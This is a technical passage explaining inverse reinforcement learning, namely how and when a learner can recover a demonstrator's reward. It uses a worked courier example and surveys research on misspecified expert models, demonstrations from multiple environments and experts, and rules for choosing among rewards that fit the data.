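Identifiable weights can still be wrong. If the courier can also reach the goal by a plain route, the feature differences include (0, 1) as well as (1, 1), which together constrain the weights in every direction. If the courier usually takes the blue route out of habit, the learner then infers unique weights, but they are wrong because its model of the expert does not account for habits.

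In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans describe three other things that a learner can get wrong about an expert: the actions available, the information the expert had, and the expert's long-term plans. They argue that in each case, a learner trained only to predict actions can easily reach false conclusions about the expert's values.

A learner that is wrong about which actions were available can infer a badly wrong weight where the demonstrations would otherwise have left it undetermined. Suppose the learner's map shows a plain route to the goal that roadworks had closed. In 100 trips, the courier took A 90 times, B 10 times and the plain route never. To explain why the courier never took the plain route, the learner has to lower the weight on the goal and raise the weight on blue tiles without limit, keeping their sum at 2.197. With an accurate map, it would have had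 no evidence for preferring such weights. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite a study by Freedman and colleagues that found such errors can be catastrophic in some cases.

A learner can infer the wrong goal if it is mistaken about what a person knows. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who walks to a café without knowing that it has closed. A learner that assumes the person knew would conclude that they wanted a walk, not a drink.

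Steinhardt and Evans describe a long-term plan in which someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100. A learner that concludes the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 per cent of the actions correctly. One that understands the plan could predict all of them, but a small error in its account of the plan could bring it below 99 per cent, and the worse explanation would then be preferred. Steinhardt and Evans accept that the details of how someone studies, for instance, would reveal that they are working towards an exam, but warn against relying on such details. They note that linguists' theories of grammar led people to expect better language models from tree structures, but simpler models that ignored the trees predicted words better.

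They also ran a small simulation in which Alice had nine days to finish a tedious task and left it until the last day. One learner modeled her as choosing the best action apart from random noise. After six days, it assigned a very high probability to finishing mattering less to her than the effort it would take. When she did the work on day nine, its estimate returned to roughly where it had started, because it treated the whole sequence as noise. A second learner, which allowed that Alice might give too much weight to the near future, never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

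### How far a wrong model misleads

Skalse and Abate (2023) work out which errors in the model of the expert are tolerable when the learner has unlimited data. They count an error as tolerable if the learned reward has the same optimal policies as the true reward or, under a stricter standard, if it ranks all policies in the same order.

| Model of the expert | Still finds the right optimal policies if | Still ranks all policies correctly if |
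|---|---|---|
| Always takes a best action | the model is exactly right | never guaranteed |
| Boltzmann: takes actions of higher value more often, by a fixed exponential formula | the expert takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | only the amount of noise is wrong |
| Maximum causal entropy | no simple description | only the amount of noise is wrong |

Under the Boltzmann model's tolerance in the middle column, the expert can depart from the formula in almost any way as long as the best action remains the most common. But the courier with the habit falls outside this tolerance, because the courier takes one of two equally good routes four times as often as the other.

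None of the models tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities under either standard, except in trivial environments. For example, suppose an expert is indifferent between a reward of 1 now and a reward of R ten steps later. If the expert's discount factor is 0.9, R must be about 2.87, but a learner that assumes 0.99 would infer that R is about 1.11. The expert would then choose R over an immediate reward of 2 if R were also immediate, while the learner would choose the 2. Skalse and Abate find this sensitivity surprising because researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily.

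Limiting the rewards to weighted sums of features leaves their results largely unchanged, but it can remove particular failures. For example, if only a single transition can ever carry a reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are best.

These standards are strict, because a reward that is very slightly wrong fails them just as a disastrous one does. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask instead how far off the reward is when the model of the person is off by a given amount. They measure the model's error with the KL divergence, which is zero when the model predicts the person's action probabilities exactly and grows as the predictions get worse.

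Hong and colleagues describe a worst case for continuous actions. For any set of demonstrations and any limit on the model's error, however small, there is a possible person whom the model fits within that limit but for whom the learner's squared error exceeds half of its maximum. They construct this person by changing the action probabilities only at the exact actions demonstrated, which they consider unlikely to happen in practice.

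Under a smoothness condition that excludes such cases, they prove a more hopeful result:

average squared error in the weights ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

The constant c measures how sharply the probability of an action curves as the weights change. Improving the model then lowers the upper bound on the reward error. If the expert is more short-sighted than the model assumes, the divergence is at most proportional to the error in the discount factor. However, the guarantee can be very loose. With five actions, rewards between −1 and 1, a true discount factor of 0.9 and an assumed one of 0.99, the upper bound on the divergence is 900.

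Hong and colleagues' experiments are more encouraging than the bound. In three grid worlds, simulated people either underestimated how often their movements would go astray or were too short-sighted. In a spacecraft-landing game, simulated pilots misjudged the engine's power or had not finished learning to fly. In all these tests, small errors in the learner's model of the person led to small errors in the inferred reward. The researchers also recorded ten people playing the landing game, who tended to crash before travelling far enough sideways because they did not allow properly for gravity. The error in the reward fell as the researchers moved the learner's model from a near-perfect pilot towards a policy cloned from these people.

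Each of these tests had a single unknown number, either the reward at the goal or the position of the landing pad, so there was no second feature to confuse it with. In the theory, Hong and colleagues similarly assume that the true reward is unique, because they treat identifiability as a separate question. In the delivery example, moving the weights along (1, −1) leaves every action probability unchanged, so the curvature c is zero in that direction and the bound becomes infinite.

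The hopeful result holds for habits when nothing else is confounded. If the courier took the blue route on 55 per cent of successful trips instead of 80, the learned weight on a blue tile would be 0.20 instead of 1.39, and the weight on the goal would be 1.40. The learner would usually prefer the plain route to a detour that crosses three blue tiles and misses the goal, but it would prefer the detour if it crossed ten. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that some environments amplify small errors in this way, so they bound the error in the reward rather than the loss in performance.

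Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to measuring the error by the distance between weights. For a single valued feature, weights of 0.01 and −0.01 are close but lead to opposite behaviour, while 1 and 100 are far apart but lead to the same behaviour. They instead use a distance that is zero only when two rewards rank all policies alike, and conclude that very mild errors in the model can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. The two papers are compatible, because Skalse and Abate ask what a learner can guarantee for every possible reward, whereas Hong and colleagues show what tends to happen with a few plausible biases. Skalse and Abate's result is the safer guide when features are confounded, because Hong and colleagues' result assumes that they are not.

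Learning a model of the expert along with the reward does not solve the problem, because the same behaviour can fit opposite rewards. A courier who wants to deliver parcels and usually does what they want behaves exactly like one who wants to avoid delivering them and usually does the opposite of what they want. According to Skalse and Abate's long 2024 article, Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that degenerate solutions always exist when a program learns both the model and the reward from the same behaviour, even if it favours simple explanations. Shah and colleagues tried learning the two in separate steps in 2019 and had serious practical difficulties.

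### What more demonstrations cannot correct

More demonstrations reduce sampling error. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Their measure excludes error in free directions, which may not shrink at all.

When the model of the expert is wrong, the weights converge at the same rate, but to whichever values best reproduce the expert's trajectories under that model. This is what happens with the courier who has the habit.

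A wrong model of the demonstrator may not fit the demonstrations poorly enough to reveal the error. Cao and colleagues' theorem applies to any policy that takes every action with some probability, whatever produced it. If the reward can take any value for each state and action, the maximum causal entropy model therefore fits a procrastinator, a forgetful person or someone with false beliefs as well as it fits an expert who follows the model. Limiting the reward to a short list of features makes a poor fit possible, but a reward with two weights still fits the habitual courier's choices among three routes perfectly.

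Only behaviour in different circumstances could then reveal the mistake. For example, if the demonstrator could choose only between the plain route and the three blue tiles, which don't lead to the goal, a few deliveries by the plain route would be strong evidence against the learned weights.

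## Demonstrations from several environments and several experts

One more choice is enough to finish the delivery example. The courier's choices between routes A and B told the learner only that w_1 + w_2 = 2.197. Suppose the courier then works in a new street with two other routes. One reaches the goal without crossing a blue tile, (1, 0), and the other crosses a blue tile but misses the goal, (0, 1). If the courier takes the route to the goal on 90 per cent of trips, then

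w_1 − w_2 = ln 9 ≈ 2.197

Adding the two equations gives 2w_1 = 4.394, so the weights are (2.197, 0), the true values. A courier who cared only about blue tiles would have made the same choices between A and B but taken the blue route on 90 per cent of trips in the new street, and the equations would then give weights of (0, 2.197).

The new street helps because its feature difference is (1, −1), so the choice between its routes depends on the difference between the two weights, which routes A and B left undetermined. A street where one route had two deliveries and two blue tiles and the other had neither would not have helped, because its feature difference is (2, 2) and the choice would depend on the same sum of weights as before. With 100 trips in each of the two useful streets, the standard error of each weight is about 0.24.

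A courier who never makes mistakes reveals less. Choosing the goal over the tile adds only w_1 ≥ w_2 to the earlier condition that w_1 + w_2 ≥ 0. Together these conditions rule out three quarters of the possible directions for the weights, but they still allow a courier who values a blue tile almost as much as a delivery. To measure the relative value of two features, the learner has to vary the trade-off the courier faces between them.

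### Choosing the environments

Amin and Singh worked out how few environments a learner needs if it can design them. They assume that the expert always takes a best action, that the reward depends only on the state, and that the learner can set the transition probabilities however it likes. Their method is a pair of binary searches:

1. Group the states into pairs. In each state, one action keeps the expert there and the other moves them to the paired state. An expert who stays shows that the present state is worth at least as much as its partner. One environment can test all the pairs at once, so each round halves the number of candidates for the best state. Another series of rounds finds the worst state.
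2. Make the best and worst states permanent. In every other state, offer a choice between staying forever and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise.
3. Raise α in the states where the expert gambled, lower it where the expert stayed, and repeat. If the expert is indifferent at some α, the state's reward is 1 − α on a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best.

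The number of environments needed grows in proportion to log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the largest error allowed. For 100 states and an error of 0.01, the method needs about 20 environments, and doubling the number of states adds only two. The only remaining ambiguity is about units and constants, which is harmless.

In the delivery example, a courier who cares only about blue tiles does best on the route with three of them. This courier would give up the end of route A for a gamble between their best and worst outcomes whenever the chance of the worst was below two thirds. A courier who cares only about the goal would never accept such a gamble, because route A already gives them their best outcome.

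Amin and Singh accept that this much control over an environment is usually impossible, so they also consider a learner that chooses from a fixed list of environments. The learner tracks the feasible reward set and at each step picks the environment guaranteed to rule out the largest volume of it, whatever the expert does. Ruling out rewards has diminishing returns, since an environment never removes more when the learner tries it later, so this greedy rule does nearly as well as the best plan. If the best plan can guarantee to remove a certain volume with n environments, the greedy rule comes within ε of that volume using n·ln(V/ε) environments, where V is the starting volume.

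They illustrate the problem with an agent in a maze that always takes a shortest path to square x and passes through square y when it can. The agent may value y a little, or y may just be on the way. Its behavior in a second maze shows that it does value y. In a third, the agent goes to y instead of x when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, which limits how much more x can be worth to it than y.

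The experiment used simulated agents on a 10-by-10 grid, with one square worth 10, five worth 1 and the rest worth nothing. The learner could build walls and see the agent's whole policy. With a single maze, even the best of many combinations of maze and settings misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5. After 25 mazes, the greedy learner's largest error averaged 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that picked mazes at random. An error of 0.97 could leave the learner unable to tell a square worth 1 from a worthless one. The greedy learner's average fell to 0.97 after 16 mazes.

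### Corrections across tasks

A deployed learner seldom chooses its own tasks. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) study a learner that acts for the same person in a series of tasks chosen by someone else, possibly an adversary. Each task has its own known reward, such as one for parking in a space. The person also has a reward that is unknown to the learner and the same in every task, which might penalize boxing in neighbouring cars. In each task the learner proposes a policy, and the person demonstrates a better one only if the proposal is worse than optimal by more than ε.

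Their algorithm keeps an ellipsoid that contains every set of weights still possible, and acts on the weights at its centre. When the person corrects it, the learner compares the features of the person's policy with those of its own. It discards the half of the ellipsoid where the person's policy outscores the learner's by less than it does at the centre, then finds the smallest ellipsoid that contains the remaining half.

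In the delivery example, suppose each weight lies between −1 and 1 and the true weights are (1, 0). The learner starts at the centre, (0, 0), and takes route B, and the person corrects it by taking A. The new centre is (0.33, 0.33), which divides the credit equally between the goal and the blue tile, as maximum entropy IRL did. Next, the learner must choose between the plain route to the goal and three blue tiles, and it chooses the tiles. The person's second correction moves the centre to about (0.64, −0.10), and the learner would now deliver the parcel.

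Every correction shrinks the ellipsoid by at least a fixed proportion, so the total number of corrections is at most

2d(d + 1)·ln(4√d/ε)

where d is the number of features. For two features and ε = 0.1, this is 48, however many tasks there are. No algorithm can avoid a number of mistakes proportional to d·log(1/ε) in the worst case. The bound therefore grows with every unvalued feature on the list, because the learner may have to make mistakes to find out that the feature is worth nothing.

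The theorem limits how many mistakes the learner makes, but not how serious each one is. It also relies on the person noticing the mistakes. Amin and colleagues say that a poor policy arguably should not count as a mistake if the person fails to notice it. That is reasonable for matters of taste but less so for harm that appears later.

When the person demonstrates single trajectories instead of whole policies, they should start from the state where the learner went wrong. A demonstration from the beginning might never reach that state and so might provide no information about the error.

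Changing the task's reward can partly replace changing the environment. Amin and colleagues describe a fixed environment in which a learner that sets the extra rewards can find the person's reward for every state to within ε, after a number of demonstrations proportional to log(1/ε). However, if some combination of features has the same total under every policy, no extra reward will reveal its weight. An employer who pays the courier different bonuses for taking route A can measure w_1 + w_2 precisely, but would need another street to separate w_1 from w_2.

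### Two experts with the same reward

With noisy experts, two environments may be enough. One such expert determines the reward only up to potential shaping, which leaves the value V of each state free. If a second expert has the same reward in another environment, both sets of values must produce that one reward:

log π_1(a|s) + V_1(s) − γ_1 E_1[V_1(s′)] = log π_2(a|s) + V_2(s) − γ_2 E_2[V_2(s′)]

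There is one such equation for every state and action. With |S| states, the unknowns are the 2|S| values, |S| for each expert. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the experts identify the reward up to a constant if and only if

rank [I − γ_1 T_1a , I − γ_2 T_2a] = 2|S| − 1

Here T_1a and T_2a are the two experts' transition matrices for action a, and the matrix in brackets has one row of blocks for each action. Its rank, which is the number of independent equations, can't reach 2|S| because adding a constant to every reward never changes what either expert does.

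*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives a two-state example that can pass or fail this test. Both experts want to be in state 1, and each has two actions. The first expert's next state is state 0 with probability 0.75, whichever action they take. The second expert's next state is state 0 with probability 0.25, except that one action in state 0 raises this probability to 0.25 + β.

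If β = 0, neither expert can influence the next state, so both choose their actions at random, as would an expert who hated state 1. The rank is 2, but identifying the reward requires a rank of 3. If β is greater than 0, the second expert slightly avoids the action that makes state 0 more likely, the rank rises to 3, and the experts' demonstrations identify the reward.

The two experts may also share an environment and differ only in their discount factors. This works when the actions have sufficiently different effects. Rolland and colleagues give a case with three states and two actions in which two discount factors leave the rank at 4 instead of the required 5. Observing a third expert with another discount factor removes the remaining ambiguity.

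If one part of the state changes on its own, unaffected by actions or by the rest of the state, demonstrations cannot show how much the experts value it, however many experts there are. Rain in the courier's city is an example, and Rolland and colleagues give others from economics, such as customer demand and stock market fluctuations.

Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of d features can solve this problem. The test then uses a larger matrix that includes the features, and the experts' demonstrations determine the weights exactly if its rank is 2|S| + d. If some weighted sum of the features is the same everywhere, as with the five road positions in Abbeel and Ng's driving simulator, the reward can be determined only up to an added constant, and the required rank is one lower.

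Rolland and colleagues tried both tests on a standard model of a firm that decides how much to invest. The model has 400 states, one for each combination of 20 levels of capital and 20 levels of productivity, and the firm can't influence its productivity. With an unrestricted reward, the rank with two experts was 552, below the 799 needed for identification. With three features (sales, remaining capital and investment), the rank was 803, exactly the number needed, and the method recovered the true weights of 1, 1 and −1.

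For single choices like the courier's, the feature test simply requires that the feature differences from all the streets together span every direction. With two features, the differences (1, 1) and (1, −1) pass, while (1, 1) and (2, 2) fail. The test still assumes that the list contains everything the experts value.

A learner that will work in only one new environment also doesn't need to identify the reward fully. Rolland and colleagues show that every reward that fits the first two experts will produce the right policy in a third environment exactly when an expert there would add no further information about the reward. They tested this on a grid where wind pushes the agent around. The experts could never reveal how much they valued each wind direction, but after observing four experts in different winds, the learner could find the right policy for any other distribution of winds. The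 missing values did no harm because nobody could control the wind.

### When two environments are too similar

The rank test was easy to pass in Rolland and colleagues' experiments. All 100 pairs of randomly generated environments passed, as did two grids that differed only in how often the agent slipped. But the test assumes that the learner knows each expert's action probabilities exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour object that a learner with a finite number of demonstrations can only find a reward under which the experts are approximately optimal. Such a reward may be badly wrong even when the rank condition holds.

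In their two-state example, with β = 0.01, the second expert chooses the better action in state 0 about 50.2 per cent of the time. An expert who hated state 1 would choose that action about 49.8 per cent of the time. The learner would have to see about 50,000 choices in state 0 for the difference to equal two standard errors. With fewer, it could easily infer the reversed reward, under which both experts still look almost optimal.

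Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour then move the learner to an environment where one action in state 1 stays there and the other leads to state 0, which always leads back to state 1. A planner with the true reward would stay in state 1, but one with the reversed reward would leave at every opportunity. With a discount factor of 0.9, the second planner's discounted true reward would average 5.0 out of a possible 9.5.

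They replace the yes-or-no rank condition with an angle. The rewards that fit one expert exactly form a flat surface in the space of all rewards, and the true reward lies where the two experts' surfaces meet. If the surfaces are almost parallel, a small error in the position of either one moves their intersection a long way. The smallest angle between the surfaces is always zero, because they share the direction that adds a constant to the reward, which never matters. The relevant angle is the next smallest, the second principal angle θ_2, and the rank condition requires only that it be greater than zero.

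If the learned reward makes both experts optimal to within ε, then a policy trained on it in any other environment with the same states and actions loses at most

ε / (ησ·sin²(θ_2/2))

The constants η and σ describe how strongly changes in the reward affect behaviour. In the two-state example with β = 0.01, the angle is about a third of a degree, and dividing by the squared sine multiplies the error by roughly 100,000. For small angles, doubling the angle cuts the bound to a quarter.

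The bound is a worst case and can be extremely loose. For the usual model of a noisy expert, with rewards of up to 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the constants include a factor of e^20, or about 485 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large. Their conditions are also only sufficient, so a reward may transfer well even when the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

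Their experiment supports the general pattern. Two simulated experts crossed a windy grid, one with a north wind and the other with an east wind, and the learner saw between 1,000 and a million demonstrations from each. Stronger winds made the two environments more different and increased the angle. The learned reward was then closer to the true one, and it transferred better to a south wind and to a grid where the actions swapped directions.

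They also prove that, with a single expert, a reward learned in one environment transfers approximately to environments close enough to it, with closeness this time measured by the largest angle between the surfaces. So a designer can make a learned reward safer by collecting demonstrations in very different environments or by using the reward only in environments very similar to the original.

### Teachers with slightly different tastes

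All these results assume that the experts share one reward. Real people have different tastes. Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, study a favourable case. Each teacher i has weights

w_i = w* + η_i

where w* is a reward common to everyone and η_i is that teacher's own random deviation. Each teacher behaves optimally for their own weights, and the learner sees one trajectory from each. All the teachers work in the same environment, and the learner wants to do well there under w*.

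A learner that matches the teachers' average features does about as well as one that picks a teacher at random and copies them. This follows from the usual argument for feature matching, applied to w*. With two features, a discount factor of 0.9, a 5 per cent chance of failure and a tolerance equal to a tenth of a feature's largest possible total, the guarantee requires about 53,000 teachers.

Copying a random teacher works reasonably well when their tastes are close to w*. Teacher i prefers their own policy to the best policy for w*, which limits their loss under the common reward:

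w*·μ* − w*·μ_i ≤ η_i·(μ_i − μ*)

Here μ_i is the vector of feature expectations for the teacher's policy, and μ* is the corresponding vector for the best policy under w*. Small deviations by the teacher therefore cause only a small loss. If the deviations are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the average loss is at most proportional to dσ, where d is the number of features.

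Adding more teachers does not reduce this loss, because the average teacher stays slightly wrong. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that in the worst case no algorithm can do better, even with infinitely many teachers. In their example, a third of the teachers prefer each of three actions, although one action is best under the common reward. Another common reward, with a different best action, produces the same split, so the best action cannot be identified from the data.

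In easier cases, a learner can outperform the teachers by modeling how they differ. Noothigattu and colleagues consider problems with a single decision, where the teachers' weights are normally distributed around a common set. They search for the common weights that best predict how many teachers choose each action. In simulations with 500 teachers, this method nearly always found the best action across a wide range of settings, including many where another action was more popular.

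These methods work only if the experts' deviations are centred on the intended reward. Suppose many couriers who never make mistakes choose between two routes to the goal, one of which crosses a blue tile. If their tastes for blue tiles vary evenly around zero, half take each route, and maximum entropy IRL gives the tile a weight of zero. If a shared quirk raises their average taste by one standard deviation, 84 per cent take the blue route. The learned weight is then ln(84/16), or about 1.66, and adding more couriers would not correct it. Nor would penalising features whose weights vary between experts, since the experts agree. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge a moral version of this problem, in which the teachers' values are not centred on a reasonable moral system and a learner picks up undesirable behaviour from them.

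When experts share a habit, demonstrations from a different environment can do more to correct for it than adding any number of experts. One example is the courier who cares only about the goal but habitually crosses the blue tile. The table shows how well maximum entropy IRL fits the courier's behaviour with the original trips alone, and with an equal number of trips added from the street where the choice is between the goal and a blue tile.

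| | Courier | Learned from the three routes: (0.59, 1.39) | Learned from both streets: (2.31, 0.72) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue route to the goal | 72% | 72% | 65% |
| Plain route to the goal | 18% | 18% | 32% |
| Route B | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| Goal over blue tile, in the new street | 90% | 31% | 83% |

The added trips halve the weight on blue and make the goal worth slightly more than three blue tiles. They also leave a visible misfit, because no pair of weights can reproduce all the courier's choices. With enough trips, the misfit could establish that something in the learner's model was wrong, but it would not by itself show whether the cause was a habit, a missing feature or a mistake about which routes were open.

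## Choosing one reward among those that fit

A learner often has to make do with the demonstrations it already has. In the delivery example, every pair of weights with

w_1 + w_2 = 2.197

fits the courier's choices between routes A and B equally well, and the learner needs some other reason to prefer one pair. Without such a reason, the choice can depend on accidents of the software. As Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, point out, a solver that has only the constraints from near-optimal experts may return a degenerate reward, such as one that scores every state and action the same.

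### Small and simple rewards

A common rule is to choose the smallest weights. If size means Euclidean length, this gives (1.099, 1.099), the equal split that makes three blue tiles worth more than a delivery. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) describes some early IRL methods that instead choose the reward under which the expert's policy beats the next-best alternative by the widest margin. If neither weight can exceed 1, the widest margin between A and B comes from (1, 1), another equal split.

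Statisticians often penalise the L1 norm, |w_1| + |w_2|, when they want a model to use few variables. On the delivery line, this norm is 2.197 for every split without a negative weight, so the penalty favours neither the goal nor the tile. If the learner instead records the blue floor as four square feet rather than one tile, the constraint becomes w_1 + 4w_2 = 2.197. The L1 norm is then smallest at (0, 0.549), so the change of units makes the penalty wrongly put all the weight on blue floor and none on the goal.

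Counting the non-zero weights avoids the problem with units. It rules out the equal split but leaves "goal only" and "blue only" tied at one weight each.

Choosing the simplest reward can favour the wrong feature. Suppose a courier values delivering a parcel and collecting a signature equally, and always crosses one blue tile for each. A reward for crossing blue tiles then explains the courier's behaviour with one weight, while the true reward needs two, so minimising either the L1 norm or the number of nonzero weights selects the tiles.

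### Rewards that rarely change

Shehab and colleagues apply simplicity to a different part of the problem. They study experts whose reward may change from one time step to the next, such as an animal that explores, gets thirsty and later goes home. They assume maximum entropy behaviour over a fixed number of steps and consider two kinds of prior knowledge.

One way to choose among the rewards that fit is to assume that the reward seldom changes. An algorithm based on this assumption works backwards from the last step, extending an interval for as long as a single reward can explain all the behaviour in it. When no single reward can, the algorithm records a change and starts a new interval. This provably finds the smallest possible number of changes in polynomial time. The assumption can exclude many shaped rewards, because the expert's behaviour usually varies as the end approaches and one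 reward has to explain all of it.

The other assumption is that a few unknown features account for the reward at every step. If each column of a matrix lists the rewards at one step, the number of features needed is the rank of the matrix. Minimising rank is hard, so the method instead minimises the sum of the matrix's singular values, which is a convex problem.

In a 5-by-5 grid with 50 time steps, the backward algorithm recovered all five changes when it had the expert's exact policy or 8 million trajectories, but only about one with 200,000 trajectories. The low-rank method recovered two features, one for being at home and one for being at the water. Its reward also transferred well to grids with new barriers or "sticky" cells. In the grid with barriers, the resulting policy had a log-likelihood of −1.252, close to the −1.250 for the true reward, while ordinary maximum entropy IRL scored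 −1.324. This comparison favoured the new method because ordinary IRL had to use a single reward for all 50 steps.

Neither assumption helps with the blue tile. If the courier's tastes are constant, every way of splitting the 2.197 involves no changes and has rank one. Even in the grid, infinitely many sets of features gave the same rewards, and the researchers used the true features to align the recovered ones before comparing them.

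### Rewards that depend only on the state

A designer can also require that the reward not depend on the action. This rules out some shaped rewards, including the earlier one that gave a reward for the left turn at the depot but not the right turn, and so led a courier into a dead end.

A state-only reward can still cause the same mistake. If the bridge and the road each have a potential of 5, the reward at the depot rises by 4.5 whichever way the courier turns, and the rewards at the bridge and the road each fall by 5. While both routes are open, each is worth 4.5 + 0.9 × (1 − 5) = 0.9, as under the true reward. If the left turn now leads to a dead end with a reward of zero, turning left is worth 4.5 and turning right is still worth 0.9, so the planner turns left.

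Giving the courier more choices in the original environment would prevent this. With deterministic moves and a state-only reward, all the places the courier can reach in one step from the same place must have the same potential. If the courier can also wait anywhere, each place must have the same potential as its neighbours, which leaves only a harmless constant. Being able to wait would also distinguish the blue tile from the goal, because a courier who only wanted blue tiles could stand on one indefinitely. Without such a choice, the state-only rule cannot distinguish them, since reaching the goal and standing on a tile are both facts about the state.

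Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose a test for when a learned state-only reward will transfer to any other dynamics. They assume that the true reward is also state-only and that the discount factor is close to 1. The test is

rank(P − I) = |S| − 1

where P holds the probabilities of moving between states under the expert's policy. They prove that large random transition matrices almost always pass.

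But passing the rank test is not enough to identify the reward. In the earlier two-state example, one expert moves to state 0 with probability 0.75 whatever they do. The rows of P − I are (−0.25, 0.25) and (0.75, −0.75), so its rank is 1, as the test requires. Yet this expert acts at random whether they like or dislike state 1. The proof shows only that the difference between two rewards fixes the potential linking them, up to a constant, so the potential could still vary between states.

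Despite this gap in the theory, state-only rewards transferred well in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. They learned rewards in simulated mazes and for a four-legged robot, then used them to train new policies in mazes with other layouts, for a disabled robot and for one with legs twice as long. In all five tests, policies trained with their preferred method performed nearly as well as those trained on the true reward. This method infers the reward using a reinforcement learning algorithm that learns only from its current policy's experience, then trains the new policy using one that also reuses older experience. Using the second algorithm for both stages worked poorly. However, the researchers did not deliberately pair the goal with an unvalued feature in any of these tasks.

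### The centre of the feasible set

If there is no reason to prefer one reward in the feasible set over the others, a learner could take their average. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) presents this as a compromise between picking an arbitrary reward and preparing for the worst one.

The set of rewards that fit has no limits, so averaging it requires choosing which part to include. This choice matters even on the delivery line. If each weight can range from −5 to 5, the centre is (1.099, 1.099). With the same limits but blue floor measured in square feet, the centre is (0, 0.549), so the goal gets no weight.

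Lazzati and Metelli find a related bias in the usual choice, which gives equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1. This weighting can make some expert policies more probable than others before any demonstration is seen. They remove the bias by bounding the values of states and the advantages of actions instead of the rewards. The correction applies to the environment where the demonstrations took place and may fail in another.

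Their averages have simple formulas. For an expert who always takes the best action, the average reward is 1 for the expert's action in each visited state and 0 for every other action there. For a maximum causal entropy expert who can reach every state, it is

r(s,a) = log π(a|s)

Both can be estimated from demonstrations without a model of the environment. If the model of the expert is right, planning with either in the original environment gives a policy that is optimal for the true reward.

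The formula for the perfect expert gives a reward that treats every habit as a goal. In simulations on a 10-by-10 grid, Lazzati and Metelli reversed the effect of the movement actions and planned with the average reward. The resulting policies tended to "replay" the expert's actions in the states where the expert had taken them. Using this reward may be a sensible default when nothing else is known, but it defeats much of the purpose of learning a reward.

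### Selecting features automatically

A shorter feature list leaves fewer rewards to choose from. Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki (2024), in *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start with every state variable, its square and its product with each other variable. Matching all of these would reproduce the mean and covariance of the expert's states. Their method then discards most of them in three steps:

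1. Estimate how common each state is in the demonstrations.
2. Multiply the estimates along each trajectory and take the logarithm, which gives the trajectory's estimated log-probability.
3. Keep the features whose trajectory totals correlate most strongly with this number, as measured by an F-statistic.

In maximum entropy IRL, a trajectory's log-probability is its reward minus a constant, so a feature that predicts the log-probability should help predict the reward.

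Baimukashev and colleagues tested the selected features on three standard control tasks. In CartPole, where the task is to balance a pole on a cart, the policy learned with the selected features scored 454.9 out of 500, compared with 114.7 with every candidate feature and 92.9 with features picked by hand. In the other two tasks, selecting features worked about as well as using them all. The researchers suggest that noise or spurious correlations in the full list may have hurt learning.

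This kind of selection can remove a feature that has little connection with the expert's behaviour. It would not remove the blue tile, because the goal and the tile have identical totals on routes A and B and therefore get identical F-statistics.

Habits are a worse problem. The courier described earlier takes the blue route to the goal on 72 per cent of trips, the plain route on 18 per cent and route B on 10 per cent. If we use these frequencies as the probabilities, the correlation with log-probability is 0.98 for the blue tile and 0.70 for the goal. A learner that kept only the feature with the higher correlation would therefore keep the blue tile, which is only a habit, and discard the goal. Kim and colleagues similarly criticise maximum-likelihood methods for tending to give more reward to whatever the expert visits often.

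### Keeping several rewards

Bayesian IRL doesn't have to choose a single reward. It starts with a prior, p(w), which gives the probability of each set of weights before the learner sees any demonstrations, and updates it with Bayes' rule:

p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w) p(w)

Here D is the set of demonstrations, and p(D | w) is the probability that an expert with weights w would produce them. The result is the posterior. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses a uniform prior, while *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) builds its prior from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for each weight.

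If the courier's learner uses that normal distribution as its prior, its posterior after very many trips fixes the sum of the weights at 2.197. The distribution of their difference stays the same as in the prior, because the courier's choices between A and B do not depend on the difference. The goal's weight therefore has a mean of 1.099 and a standard deviation of 0.71, and the tile's weight is 2.197 minus the goal's.

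A learner that plans with the mean uses the equal split again, but it also has a measure of its uncertainty, which the single estimate lacked. It assigns a 22 per cent probability to a delivery being worth more than three blue tiles.

A prior centred on (2, 0), with the same spread, would help more. The posterior mean would be (2.10, 0.10), and the learner would deliver the parcel. The preference for the goal would come entirely from the prior, which a designer or a language model might supply.

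Computing a posterior is expensive because the learner has to work out how an expert would behave under each candidate reward. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduce the cost by learning a distribution over the long-term values of actions. The corresponding rewards then follow from

R(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[max Q(s′,a′)]

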